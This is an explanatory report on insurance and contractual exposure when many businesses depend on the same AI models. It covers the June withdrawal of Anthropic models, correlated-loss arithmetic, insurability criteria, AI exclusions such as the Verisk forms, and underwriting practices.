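On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as the legal publication Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored some access in late June and the rest on 1 July. The order concerned particular models, so even a customer with no military business could lose access to one. An insurer trying to find the defence contractors affected by the Pentagon's ban needed to know which policyholders used any Anthropic product. Identifying the policyholders exposed in June required knowing which model each one used, and few application forms ask for that.

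Three kinds of contract term usually determine what a customer gets when a model becomes unavailable, and none is designed for a government order.

A suspension clause lets the provider interrupt the service in stated circumstances, which commonly include being legally required to do so. If the clause applies, the interruption is not a breach of contract, and the customer may be unable to claim its losses from the provider.

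A developer's promise to notify customers before retiring an old model covers closures that the developer plans. It cannot stop a government from having a model withdrawn immediately, and it may not apply to a model that is due to return.

Service credits reduce a later bill if the service was unavailable for longer than the contract allows. Providers often exclude interruptions outside their control. Credits are a share of the fee, not of the customer's loss. A bank that pays $10,000 a month for its complaints tool and receives a 25% credit gets $2,500, which would pay few employees to answer letters by hand for 19 days. Liability caps may limit any larger claim.

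These terms do not pass automatically from one contract to the next. A cloud platform that resells a developer's model has its own terms, and so does the vendor that rents the model from the platform. The vendor might receive a credit from the platform and owe the bank nothing. Or it might have promised the bank uninterrupted service without a matching promise from the platform, in which case the vendor bears the loss and may be too small to pay. To find out who would bear the loss, an underwriter has to compare the vendor's contract with the platform to its contract with the bank.

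Mayer Brown suggests that if removing Claude delays a defence contract or makes it more expensive, the contractor may be able to recover some of the cost from the government, provided it has documented the effects. A lender to such a contractor could reasonably ask to see that record. A commercial customer that lost a model in June would need a similar right in its own contract to recover its costs.

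### Keeping a second model ready

The usual advice is to have another model available. Whether that helps depends on what has failed, as this comparison shows for a company that normally uses one developer's newest model on one cloud.

| What fails | Older model, same developer and cloud | Same model, different cloud | Different developer, same cloud | Different developer and cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
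| A ban covers all the developer's products | No help | No help | Helps | Helps |
| The developer has to withdraw its newest models | Helps | No help | Helps | Helps |
| The cloud platform has an outage | No help | Helps | No help | Helps |
| The company's own gateway software fails | No help | No help | No help | Helps only if the route avoids the gateway |

An older Claude model, the cheapest fallback, could have been good enough in June but would have been useless under the Pentagon's ban. Even a different developer is not fully independent if it is also American, because the same department could restrict its exports. A rival complaints tool may also run on the same model.

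Even when other models are available, they may not be able to do the same work. TechNet reported that many of its members' companies had found no viable substitute for some of their uses of Claude, and that in some instances a replacement would take at least six months to develop. On 11 September, more than six months after Hegseth's announcement, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still moving classified work to other models. A spokesperson later confirmed to MeriTalk, for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had set itself a long deadline, and organisations tend to use the time they have, so the time it took partly reflects bureaucracy. But a company that had to replace a model within days could not count on moving much faster than the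 Pentagon unless it had prepared.

To prepare, a deployer has to run the second model on real work before anyone needs it. Instructions written for one model often produce worse results with another, and an agent may use its tools differently, so the deployer can learn little from a general test score. For the complaints tool, the vendor could send a few hundred old letters to both models and have the bank's staff mark the replies without knowing which model wrote them. It would need to repeat this whenever either model changed. It should also check that its account with the second supplier allows enough requests for a full day's letters, because other customers may switch at the same time.

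The bank could then ask the vendor to turn off the hosting service for an afternoon. The tool would currently switch to the API relay, and the bank would learn that the relay exists.

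## How an insurer's losses add up when clients share a model

The bank can test its fallback to learn what happens to its complaints tool when a supplier fails. Its insurer also needs to know how many other clients would lose the same supplier on the same day. Insurers already plan for this kind of accumulation from hurricanes and cyberattacks, but with AI models they often cannot tell which clients would be hit together.

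### Why insurers need losses to be independent

An insurer with enough clients can predict its total losses fairly well, even though it can't predict which clients will have them. This holds only if a loss at one client doesn't make a loss at another more likely. Suppose 600 clients each have a 0.5% chance of losing $1 million in a year, for unconnected reasons. The insurer expects three losses, or $3 million. In some years it will pay nothing and in others $5 million or $6 million, but in more than 99 years out of 100 it will pay $8 million or less.

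Correlation makes the total much harder to predict. If each of *n* clients has losses with variance *σ*² (a measure of spread), and *ρ* is the correlation between any two clients, then

variance of the total = *n* × *σ*² × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

When *ρ* is zero, the typical deviation from the average grows only with the square root of *n*, so it shrinks relative to premiums as the insurer adds clients. With 600 clients, a correlation of 0.01 makes that deviation 2.6 times as large. When losses are correlated, adding more clients of the same kind eventually does little to make total losses more predictable.

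### Four vendors, with four models or one

Suppose each of four vendors sells AI products to 150 of the 600 clients, and the insurer covers each client for up to $1 million. About once a century, the model behind a vendor's product fails so badly that half of the clients relying on it claim the full $1 million. If the vendors use four models that fail independently, one failure costs the insurer 75 × $1 million = $75 million. If all four vendors use the same model, one failure costs 300 × $1 million = $300 million.

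The expected yearly loss is $3 million in both cases (4 × 1% × $75 million with four models, and 1% × $300 million with one). The table adds two other arrangements and the 1-in-200 loss, which the year's losses should exceed no more than once in 200 years. European insurance rules base capital requirements on that figure.

| What the clients share | Cost of one event | Chance of an event in a year | Expected yearly loss | 1-in-200 loss |
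|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each client's losses have their own cause | $1 million | 95% | $3 million | $8 million |
| Four independent models, one per vendor | $75 million | 3.9% | $3 million | $75 million |
| Two independent models, each used by two vendors | $150 million | 2.0% | $3 million | $150 million |
| One model behind all four vendors | $300 million | 1.0% | $3 million | $300 million |

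An insurer that relied on its own claims history could wrongly conclude that the portfolio with one shared model is safer. That portfolio is more dangerous, but it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure, compared with 67% for the portfolio with four models.

The difference should affect the price. If the insurer held capital equal to the 1-in-200 loss, and its investors wanted 8% a year on that capital, each client would have to pay about $15,000 before expenses if the clients were spread across four models, and about $45,000 if they all used one. A large insurer would need less, because the same capital also supports its other business, and a model failure is unlikely to coincide with a hurricane. But an insurer that doesn't know whether its clients share a model can't tell which price to charge.

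The least certain assumption in the example is that half of the clients lose their full limit. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, points out that the same model may carry modest risk as a supervised drafting tool and far more inside a payment system. The insurer therefore needs to know both which model each client uses and what the client uses it for.

One event can also trigger claims on several policies held by the same client. cash.ch's *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI*, which reports on research by the reinsurer Swiss Re, describes how a single outage could bring claims from unrelated policyholders across several lines of business. If each of the 300 clients had a cyber policy and a professional liability policy, and each policy paid $1 million, the event would cost the insurer $600 million. Zhu proposes separate limits on the total paid for AI-related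 losses, called dedicated AI aggregates, partly to deal with claims that involve several policies.

### Different models that fail alike

The second row of the table assumes that four different models fail independently. The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen questioned that assumption in *The AI Resilience Challenge*, published on 23 November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the researchers distinguish concentration risk, which comes from a shared supplier, model or infrastructure, from correlation risk. Correlation risk arises when separate systems make similar mistakes because they have similar training data, assumptions or decision logic.

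An insurer's clients can suffer correlated losses without an outage. Two banks might use different complaints tools, built on different models, that both tend to mark letters in imperfect English as not urgent. Each bank would see only its own complaints. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) reports that such a connection may emerge only gradually, through claims, complaints, regulators' interventions and lawsuits at otherwise separate organisations. By then the insurer may have renewed the policies several times.

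Even a small shared weakness makes a very large loss much more likely. Suppose the four vendors use different models and each model still fails once a century, but one failure in ten comes from a flaw that all four share. A $300 million loss would then happen about once in 1,000 years. If the models were independent, all four would fail in the same year only once in 100 million years. The expected yearly loss would be $3 million and the 1-in-200 loss would be $75 million in both cases, so the insurer could not detect the shared flaw from either figure.

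The research does not show how common such flaws are. It rests on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and Business Quarter notes that it did not measure how often systemic failures occur or what they cost. A second provider still helps if the first has an outage or a government bans it, though it may not help with an error that both models make. The study's warning that using several providers gives a false sense of security, reported in Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*, is therefore too strong as a general rule.

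### Six tests of whether a risk is insurable

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether private insurers could cover the failure of a widely used model. They adapted six criteria from a list that the economist Baruch Berliner published in 1982.

| Criterion | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen at random | Met | Clients cannot predict or choose the date of a failure |
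| Insurers can assess probability and severity | Partly met | Developers publish records of incidents, but there are few to learn from |
| Losses are independent | Not met | Every client using the model is exposed at once |
| The maximum loss has a bound | Not met | The number of clients is large and growing |
| The premium is affordable | Not met | Clients would not pay a premium that covered the correlated maximum |
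| Clients do not cause losses on purpose or grow careless | Largely met | Clients do not control the developer |

Leung and colleagues consider independence and affordability the main obstacles. They contrast a model failure with a hurricane, which has an outside cause and a measurable strength. A model failure could be an update that introduces errors on certain requests, a security flaw, or a regulator's decision to pull the model from the market, such as the June order against Anthropic.

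The third failed criterion, an unbounded loss, applies to the insurance market as a whole more than to any single insurer. In the worked example, the insurer could pay at most $600 million on its 600 policies, because each has a $1 million limit. Legal costs could add to that, and the insurer's other policies may cover AI losses without mentioning AI. The finding on affordability is also less certain than it looks. The shared model triples the premium in the example to about 4.5% of the limit. Some clients would refuse to pay that, but a company that could not survive a $1 million loss might accept.

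The last judgement seems generous. Clients cannot stop a developer's model from failing, but they decide how heavily to rely on it and whether to pay for a working alternative. A client whose insurer will cover the loss has less reason to keep one ready.

The six criteria also do not include information asymmetry, where one party to a contract knows much more than the other, as a separate item. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, applied Berliner's list to generative AI and named information asymmetry as one of three main difficulties, along with very large maximum losses and large average losses. In AI supply chains, though, the client may know little more than the insurer.

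The insurance broker Aon makes a similar argument. Leung and colleagues cite Aon's Kevin Kalinich, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one client but could not easily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from an AI provider's mistake. *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026) reports another warning from Aon, in November 2026, about failures at major technology providers. Aon has a financial interest in the subject because it arranges insurance and reinsurance, but its argument follows directly from the arithmetic above.

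### Six ways to share the loss

Leung and colleagues then compared six arrangements that could make the risk easier to carry. They expect them to develop in this order:

| Arrangement | What it would do | What would set it off | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider indemnities | Cover some legal claims over a model's output, mainly about intellectual property | A claim under the provider's terms | Providers will not accept open-ended liability |
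| Diversification, backed by contractual promises | Reduce dependence on one model | An outage report, a missed service level or a failed test | The second source has to work in practice |
| An insurer owned by its members | Keep routine losses among members and buy protection against extreme ones | Members' claims for agreed types of AI incident | Works best where members have similar exposures |
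| A reinsurance pool | Spread large losses across many insurers | Total claims from a named provider's failure | Hard to define who belongs |
| A catastrophe bond | Pass extreme losses to investors | An outage, withdrawal or level of claims | No accepted measure |
| A government backstop | Pay losses too large for private capital | An official declaration and a loss threshold | Political cost; clients and insurers may take less care |

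OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud already offer indemnities, but a deployer several steps down the chain may not be covered, because the developer indemnifies its own customer, which could be a cloud platform or a software vendor. The bank's complaints tool runs on an open-weight model, so there may be no provider to offer an indemnity.

When organizations of the same kind, such as hospitals, form a member-owned insurer, their similar AI exposures make it easier for them to agree on a premium and on safety standards. But they are also likely to buy the same few AI products, so one failure could produce claims from most of the members. The insurer would depend heavily on the reinsurance it bought for extreme losses.

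A reinsurance pool helps only if its members' losses differ. Ten insurers that shared the $300 million loss in the worked example equally would pay $30 million each. If all ten had identical portfolios built on the same model, the total would be $3 billion and each would still pay $300 million. A pool organiser would need to know which models every member's clients rely on, but the members themselves often don't know.

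### Why a catastrophe bond lacks a usable trigger

Catastrophe bonds cover rare, very large losses. An insurer might raise $200 million from investors, who place the money in a trust and receive higher interest than on safer bonds. If a defined event happens before the bond matures, the trust pays the insurer and the investors lose some or all of their money. For a hurricane, the event can be a wind speed measured at a named weather station, so both sides quickly know whether the trust must pay.

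Leung and colleagues found no accepted equivalent for AI. A bond could pay when a developer's service is down for a set time, when the developer withdraws a model or returns to an earlier version, or when claims pass a threshold. But outages and withdrawals may bear little relation to what insurers lose, a mismatch known as basis risk.

A bond that pays after eight hours of downtime at a particular developer would pay in full for a ten-hour outage on a Sunday, even though clients with good fallbacks might lose almost nothing. It would pay nothing if a faulty update made the developer's model misread invoices for three weeks, which could cost $300 million without any downtime. If many hosting services ran copies of an open-weight model, no single company's downtime would measure the damage.

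A bond tied to the insurer's own claims would avoid most of this mismatch. But investors would need proof that 300 separate claims came from one failure, and some liability claims take years to settle. They would also want an estimate of how often such a failure happens, but there are too few past events to make one.

### Finding shared suppliers from outside

To estimate its exposure, an insurer first has to group its clients by supplier. Many insurers hire specialist modelling companies that already do this for cyber risk. The usual process has four steps:

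1. The insurer provides a list of clients with their industries, sizes and policy limits.
2. The modeller finds each client's internet domains and searches public data for signs of the suppliers it uses.
3. It groups the clients that appear to rely on the same supplier, which it calls a single point of failure.
4. It simulates the supplier's failure, estimates each client's loss, and adds up what the policies would pay.

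An insurer can identify some of a client's suppliers from public information. The public records for a client's internet domain can show which company handles its email or hosts its website. They sometimes contain an entry that the client added to prove to an AI company that it owned the domain. The code of a client's web page may load a chat window from a vendor's address. Job advertisements and published lists of data processors can reveal some other suppliers.

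These traces are better evidence of which AI supplier a company uses than of how it uses the AI. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, the modelling company CyberCube says, for example, that an outside scan can establish that a company uses Claude but cannot easily determine what for. The company might have a few employees using it to summarise meetings, or it might have given an agent control of its refunds. A simulated failure should produce very different losses in these two cases.

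A scan usually misses models that a vendor calls from its own server. When a bank employee opens the complaints tool, the employee's browser connects to the vendor's website. The vendor's server then sends the letter to the hosting service over a separate encrypted connection. That connection doesn't appear in the bank's domain records or web pages, and the bank's network logs show only traffic to the vendor. Scanning the vendor would not help much, because an outsider can contact its public addresses but cannot watch the connections its servers make. The call to the model would be visible if a web page made it directly from the visitor's browser, but vendors have good reason to avoid this because it could expose their API key.

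In the worked example, a scan might correctly match all 600 clients to their four vendors, but the insurer still would not know whether a single model failure would cost $75 million or $300 million. It could narrow the range by asking the four vendors which models they use, rather than asking all 600 clients. If three vendors named different models and the fourth did not reply, a single model failure could cost at most $150 million, because the fourth could share a model with only one of the others. If the three named the same model, its failure would cost at least $225 million. Vendors are not normally obliged to answer the insurer, but clients could ask on its behalf.

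A real insurer has many more vendors to track, and the answers would soon be out of date. Laux and colleagues warn that even well-meant replies to questionnaires are likely to be wrong or incomplete because companies are adopting AI so quickly. They expect that insurers will need to observe clients more frequently, from inside their systems and with their consent. CyberCube sells such analysis, but the LiteLLM attack and the search for Claude among defence contractors both support its point about incomplete answers. Observation inside a client's systems would still reveal only the vendor's name unless the vendor also shared its records.

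### Models that insurers cannot evaluate

An insurer with a complete map would know which clients share a model but not how likely that model is to fail. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re addressed this problem in June 2026. In *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, Pocock described a new category of restricted models, starting with Mythos, which Anthropic had initially released only to selected partners because it could find and exploit software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, but Gallagher Re wanted wider independent access. Pocock argued that a model nobody could evaluate independently could not be "meaningfully priced", so insurers would have to charge extra for their uncertainty (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*).

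Restricted access to a model may be a smaller problem for estimating accumulated losses than for pricing a single policy. A model with a few dozen approved users can cause losses at a few dozen clients at most, unless those users build it into products for thousands of others. The models most likely to cause a very large shared loss are the widely sold ones, which outsiders can test.

Gallagher Re criticizes standard benchmarks because they score a model on fixed tasks, while insurers want to know how it fails, how often, and whether failures would occur together across a portfolio. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) adds that developers who tune their models to the same benchmarks may make the models more alike. Average scores could then rise while failures become more correlated.

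An evaluator could test for shared errors simply by giving two models the same thousand invoices and recording which ones each misreads. If each model misreads 5% and the errors are independent, both should fail on the same two or three invoices (about 0.25%). If both fail on 30, each model shares 60% of its errors with the other. The insurer doesn't need to know whether the overlap comes from shared training data or from invoices that would be hard for any model. The test would cover everyday errors but reveal little about a rare failure that had never happened before.

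### The sceptics' case

Some people in the insurance industry think the warnings are overblown and partly a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The article covers a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage. Aon, Gallagher Re, CyberCube and Zurich also have a commercial interest, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among disinterested researchers would be.

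Claims so far also support the sceptics. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) reports that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in the insurer Allianz Commercial's current claims data. The large claims Allianz is tracking include accidents blamed on vehicle safety systems and shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements about AI. Neither type requires many clients to share a failed model. Allianz argues that the data understate the problem because claims handlers may record an AI loss as a cyber or product liability loss. That could hide many small losses, but it is less likely to hide a single event that hit hundreds of clients.

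*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is by RAND, which does not sell insurance. It found that misinformation dominated recorded AI incidents and that lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. It also identified five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across lines of insurance, but these are possibilities, not losses that insurers have paid.

The lack of a large shared loss so far is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Businesses have relied heavily on these models for just a few years, and an event that happens once a century would probably not have occurred yet. Other shared technology has caused large losses. Rosanes cites industry estimates that an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 cost between $5 billion and $15 billion, though these estimates do not show how much insurers paid.

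A stronger argument for the sceptics is that insurers can reduce their losses by lowering policy limits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises work by Martin Eling of St. Gallen, who recommends narrow cover, conservative limits and scenario-based prices. If the insurer in the worked example cut its limits from $1 million to $250,000, the $300 million event would cost it $75 million. Cover for lost income also usually starts only after a waiting period of several hours, so short outages produce few claims.

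Lower limits protect the insurer by leaving more of the loss with its clients. In the example, the 300 clients would bear the other $225 million. Some might then default on loans, so a bank that lent to many of them could also face many losses at once.

An insurer could instead keep the $1 million limits and cap its total payment for any one developer's failure. With a cap of $100 million, 300 clients that each lost $1 million would receive about a third of their losses. To apply the cap, the insurer would have to show that the same developer's model lay behind all 300 claims, and for many of them the only proof would be in a vendor's logs. Leung and colleagues expect such caps to be among the first signs that insurers take the problem seriously. They say they would be proved wrong if a serious failure at a provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market.

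## What insurance policies exclude, cover and ask about AI

An insurer can cap what it pays for one developer's failure only if its policies deal with AI, and insurers wrote most business policies without AI in mind. This leaves them with silent AI exposure, which is AI-related losses that a policy neither expressly covers nor excludes. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) compares it with "silent cyber", the losses from cyberattacks that insurers found in their ordinary policies about a decade ago.

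### One death and four policies

National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives a medical example. A doctor uses an AI scribe, a program that turns a consultation into written notes, and the scribe invents an important detail. The doctor doesn't notice, and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis. At least four policies could come into question:

- The doctor's professional liability policy covers mistakes in professional work. It should pay if the doctor read the note and missed the error. The position is less clear if the note went straight into a prescription order and no human made a decision.
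- A general liability policy covers injuries to other people, but it normally excludes professional services.
- A cyber policy covers data breaches and security failures. An invented sentence is neither, though some policies have wording broad enough to include it.
- The scribe's vendor probably has its own policy for technology errors. To benefit from it, the doctor would have to pursue the vendor, and their contract may limit the amount.

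Which policy applies usually depends much more on how the claimant frames the case than on the technology, according to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick. For the same death, a family's negligence suit against the doctor would involve one insurer, and a suit against the vendor over defective software would involve another. In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide for clients, the insurer Chubb expects many AI incidents to look like familiar claims, such as negligent advice or a privacy breach. An insurer could therefore pay for this death, record it as a misdiagnosis, and never connect it with the same AI scribe's errors at other practices.

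### The estimate that over 90% of exposure is silent

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in conventional policies whose premiums did not account for it. The paper defines agents as AI systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight. Most of the exposure was in cyber, general liability, technology errors, and directors and officers policies.

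Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. The company gains if businesses decide that their ordinary policies are inadequate. Rosanes also reported this conflict of interest in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The other 36 authors include academics and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, the insurer QBE and the broker Aon. Only Trout is responsible for everything in the report, so the list of authors does not show that the others endorse the figure.

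Trout and colleagues took the 90% figure from a fact sheet by Aon, where three of them work, and they give no method. It is unclear whether the percentage refers to premiums, policy limits or expected losses. They date the figure to March 2026 but list 31 December 2025 as the day they consulted the fact sheet. They also quote the view that insurers don't know their exposure because they don't ask about it, which would make any such measurement doubtful.

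The figure is best read as an informed guess, probably right about the direction. Specialist AI policies are few and their limits rarely exceed $50 million, so most AI losses that insurers pay today must fall under other types of policy.

Better evidence that insurers lack information comes from a 2025 survey of 144 people in London's specialist insurance market. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters there and ran the survey, described insurers as "remote to insureds' use of AI" and noted that they collected little data on it, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed nonetheless thought that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues contrast this with a Deloitte survey in which only one business in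 five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature" and the two surveys covered different businesses.

### The Verisk exclusions

Many American insurers build their policies from standard wording by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions, which Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes:

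| Form | Attaches to | Removes cover for |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability cover | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability cover | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for harm from products sold or work completed | Bodily injury and property damage |

Each form applies to harm arising out of generative AI. The definition includes any machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some invasions of privacy.

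General liability policies do not normally pay for purely financial losses, so the three forms would not affect coverage for much of what the bank could lose through its complaints tool, such as compensation for a mishandled complaint. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover professional errors, fiduciary liability, and directors and officers.

Nobody has published a count of the policies that contain the Verisk forms. Joe Lam, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were using them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and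 AIG, which filed for one, said it had no current plans to use it.

Before the forms took effect, George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. His company, Testudo, sells the AI cover that policyholders would then need. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes rising filings and forecasts that similar exclusions will spread to other kinds of policy. Competition may slow that spread, because a business can move to an insurer that doesn't use the exclusion.

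### Exclusions and AI that the policyholder does not know about

Suppose a customer complains to the bank about a payment to a builder who never finished the work. The complaints tool drafts a reply falsely stating that the builder was convicted of fraud. An employee sends it, the customer posts it online, and the builder sues the bank for defamation. If the bank's general liability policy includes CG 40 47 or CG 40 48, the insurer will probably refuse the claim.

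Now suppose the bank did not know the tool used generative AI. It had bought a program that sorted letters and filled in templates, and the vendor replaced the templates with a language model halfway through the policy year. The exclusions depend on what caused the harm, regardless of what the policyholder knew, so the bank cannot tell from the policy which of the products it uses are affected. It has to ask every vendor whether its product generates content, and ask again after major updates.

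The insurer may be no better informed. In the United States, an insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, but the proof that a model wrote the sentence about the builder would be in the vendor's logs. If the vendor kept no logs, the insurer might have to pay for a loss it meant to exclude.

Berkley's exclusion largely avoids this problem for the insurer. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, so the builder's lawyer might trigger it just by alleging that AI wrote the letter. It also excludes claims that the policyholder failed to identify AI content from a third party, which is close to the bank's position.

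The breadth of the definitions can help policyholders. A program that only labels letters as urgent arguably creates a "response", as does predictive text on a phone. *National Law Review*'s article on the medical scribe notes that a policyholder could call such an exclusion ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer. No court has yet issued a leading decision on these forms.

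### A map of 55 threats and 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues surveyed the insurance market by comparing 55 threats, from invented answers to malicious add-ons for agents, with 26 items: 14 products that offer AI cover, six conventional types of policy, and six exclusions. Three people used public documents to independently assign one of four codes to each of the 1,430 combinations, then settled disagreements by discussion.

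| Code | Combinations | Share of all | Share where insurers had taken a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% | – |

Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it, even though the contract might restrict or remove the cover, and they call the resulting 52.7% an upper limit. The figure also depends on which items they listed, and more than half of the 26 were products designed to cover AI. Each combination counts equally, so a new product with few customers has the same weight as the whole cyber insurance market. The 52.7% therefore does not measure the share of AI claims that insurers would pay, and it is compatible with Trout and colleagues' claim that most exposure is silent.

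Exclusions are even harder to count. The coders recorded only three excluded threats for the Verisk forms, because they accepted only those that the published wording plainly named. One of Berkley's forms has 39. A broader reading of "arising out of" would add many more to Verisk's total. A chart that the Geneva Association adapted from Aon's work, and that CSIS reproduces, looks far worse for policyholders. It compares 14 AI risks with eight conventional types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Much of the difference probably comes from policies that were never meant to cover the risk. For example, a patent claim under a cyber policy would be marked as excluded in Aon's chart, while Leung and colleagues might record no position.

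The matrix is more useful for individual threats. Eight products claim to cover invented answers. "Lack of provenance" (not knowing where a model or its data came from) is mostly in the silent category, and the AI products generally don't address it. No product expressly covers shadow AI (AI tools that employees use without approval), and several exclusions apply to it. These last two threats are closest to the bank's problem of depending on models it doesn't know about.

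### What insurers examine before they cover AI

The specialist market is small but growing. Armilla, one of its insurers, described a commercial property company that tried to insure its AI agent as an ordinary employee and had to buy a special policy instead, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). The products differ widely in how closely anyone looks at the AI:

| Insurer | What it covers | What it examines or requires |
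|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Liability for AI agents, up to $50 million | An audit against its own standard, AIUC-1 |
| Armilla | Errors and other AI liability, up to $25 million | Vulnerability tests, and a review of risk management against international standards |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A vendor's guarantee of its product's performance | Evaluation of the product's performance |
| Testudo | Liability of companies that use vendors' generative AI | No invasive audit; at launch it declined companies that modify foundation models |
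| Beazley | AI cover within other policies | Structured questions about AI governance |

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. Trout and colleagues describe how an audit against such a standard should work. Auditors first check technical safeguards, plans for handling incidents, and legal policies. Testers then attack the system and measure its performance every few months, and auditors repeat the full audit each year. A company that fails part of the audit gets time to fix the problem before the insurer raises its premium or declines to renew.

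Munich Re's aiSure requires a different kind of evidence. A vendor might guarantee the bank that its complaints tool will sort 95% of letters correctly. If accuracy falls to 88%, the vendor owes the bank compensation, and aiSure covers that payment. Somebody has to keep measuring the tool's results on real letters. The bank would be protected even if nobody learned why accuracy fell, which is especially useful when the cause may lie several suppliers away. But the insurer set its price by evaluating one version of the tool. If the hosting service later replaced the base model, the insurer could reasonably argue that the guarantee applied to a different product.

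Trout and colleagues provide the most detailed published list of questions. They suggest that underwriters ask whether the system is customer-facing, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight there is, and who is responsible for AI risk. They also suggest checking version control, fallback mechanisms, and the origin of training data. The list doesn't include the name of the base model, and it doesn't mention API relays or fine-tuning services. Public descriptions of the other products don't mention such questions either. A good underwriter may well ask them anyway, and a technical audit could uncover the answers, but an applicant could meet every item on this list without knowing which model it used.

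Testudo's rule shows how easily an insurer can end up covering a risk it has declined. The company that fine-tuned the model behind the complaints tool could not have bought Testudo's policy, but the bank could, because it only uses a vendor's product. Testudo would then cover the effects of the fine-tuning through the bank, and it might never find out, because it promised not to audit its customers.

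Trout and colleagues expect insurers to eventually get better information from model developers and cloud platforms, which could report how much a policyholder uses AI, which safeguards are on, and which model version it runs. Usage would be a fairer basis for the premium than revenue, since one company may run a single program that summarises documents while another has hundreds of AI agents dealing with customers. But a developer can report only on its own customers, and neither the bank nor its vendor is a customer of the developer.

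### The cost of a wrong answer

Even an honest mistake on an application form can put a policyholder's cover at risk. Suppose a form asks the bank whether any supplier passes its customers' data to a third-party AI service. The bank answers no because the vendor, forgetting the relay, has told it that everything runs on one hosted model.

If customers' letters later leak from the relay, the insurer may try to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it from its first day. The insurer would then return the premium and pay nothing, even on claims unrelated to AI. Whether the insurer succeeds depends on the applicable law and on how important the answer was to its decision.

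English law is more lenient toward businesses that make honest mistakes. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer that would only have charged a higher premium had it known the correct answer can reduce the claim in proportion. If the bank paid $60,000 and the correct answer would have raised the premium to $100,000, the bank would receive 60% of its loss. Under the Act, a business is also expected to make a reasonable search for information before it applies, which could include asking the vendor.

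A bank in this position should state in its answer what it asked the vendor, when, and what the vendor replied. The insurer then has accurate notice of how much the bank knows, and can ask for more information or charge for the uncertainty. Chubb, one of the insurers that have filed for AI exclusions, advises its clients to check their chain of vendors more carefully before renewal.

### What developers' contracts leave with the deployer

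A deployer with no insurance for a loss may be able to recover only part of it from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, limit the company's total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. Anthropic and other developers have comparable terms.

The limit is small compared with the damage a widely used product could do. A vendor that pays OpenAI $5,000 a month can recover at most $60,000. If an error in the model cost 40 of the vendor's customers $200,000 each, or $8 million in total, the vendor could recover less than 1% of that from OpenAI. The customers could recover only what their contracts with the vendor allow.

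The bank's position is worse. Its vendor reaches the commercial model through a relay, so the relay's operator holds any contract with the developer. Open licences like the main model's commonly provide the model as is and disclaim liability.

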